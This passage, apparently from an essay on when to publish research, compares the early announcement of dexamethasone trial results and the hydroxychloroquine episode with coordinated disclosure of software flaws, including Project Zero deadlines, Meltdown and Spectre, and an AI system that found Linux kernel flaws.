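| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The researchers announced the main findings on 16 June, and British hospitals could use the drug for Covid the same day. A journal published the paper on 17 July. For every 1,000 patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about 120 deaths, so many people would have died if the researchers had waited a month for the journal.

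The researchers also announced that the drug did not help patients who were not receiving oxygen. The death rate in that group was higher with dexamethasone, although the difference could have arisen by chance. If they had published only the good news, doctors might have given the drug to many people with mild illness and possibly harmed them. This is the best case for reporting harms alongside benefits, because the warning made the treatment safer without causing any delay.

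Publicizing a treatment's benefits before considering the possible harms can hurt patients, as happened with hydroxychloroquine. In March 2020, President Trump and others promoted this malaria drug after a small French study reported promising results in Covid patients. Demand rose so sharply that some people with lupus, who depend on the drug, had trouble getting it. In June, the RECOVERY trial found that the drug did not reduce deaths among patients hospitalized with Covid.

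With security flaws, preventing harm comes before publication, because publishing a flaw tells attackers what to do. Security researchers usually tell the people who maintain the software first and publish the details after a repair is available. On 4 November OpenAI reported that an automated system had found and confirmed 948 flaws in the core of Linux, the software that runs most of the internet's servers, and had written a repair for each. An attacker who already has limited access to a computer could use such a flaw to take full control of it.

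They also set a deadline, because a company that can keep a flaw secret indefinitely has less reason to fix it. Google's Project Zero security team normally gives software makers 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Flaws are also hard to keep secret for long. Researchers told chip makers in mid-2017 about Meltdown and Spectre, two serious flaws in computer processors, and everyone involved planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders worked out much of the problem from changes to Linux, and the companies had to publish six days early.

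The right deadline depends partly on how soon somebody else will find the same flaw. Suppose a repair takes 90 days and criminals have a 10% chance of discovering the flaw on their own in that time. Publishing immediately would certainly reveal it to them, whereas waiting for the repair would leave a 90% chance that they don't discover it before it is fixed.

If AI tools raise the chance of independent discovery to 60%, waiting protects people much less, and users may do better with an early warning that lets them disconnect the machines most at risk. If one system can find 948 flaws, attackers with similar tools could soon find many of them too, so deadlines may have to be shorter.

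### Reversibility and the power to misuse

The possibility of misuse is a good guide to whether harms should be addressed before research is announced. If somebody could use an announcement to hurt people before they can defend themselves, researchers should arrange the defence first. That applies to the Linux flaws and attacks on encryption, but not to dexamethasone or most theorems.

Reversibility alone is less helpful in deciding whether to delay an announcement. Nobody can unsolve a mathematics problem, but once a company has the answer, delaying the announcement does not preserve the problem for students. With dexamethasone, both announcing and waiting could have had permanent results, because some patients might have died if the announcement was wrong and others would have died if it was late. An irreversible harm justifies a delay only if somebody can use the time to prevent it, for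 example by repairing software or checking a doubtful result.

These tests also depend on who applies them. A company can exaggerate the danger of a discovery to keep it from competitors, or play down the danger to get publicity. Independent experts who see the result in confidence can correct both distortions, but they need enough time, and the company should not be able to choose only sympathetic experts.

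Some results are both useful and dangerous, such as a method for designing proteins that could produce medicines or poisons. Researchers can announce such a result and describe its risks, but give the full method only to people who need it for research or defence. No system for restricting access this way existed when the bird flu papers were under review, so anyone who may need to withhold part of a result should set one up before making the discovery.
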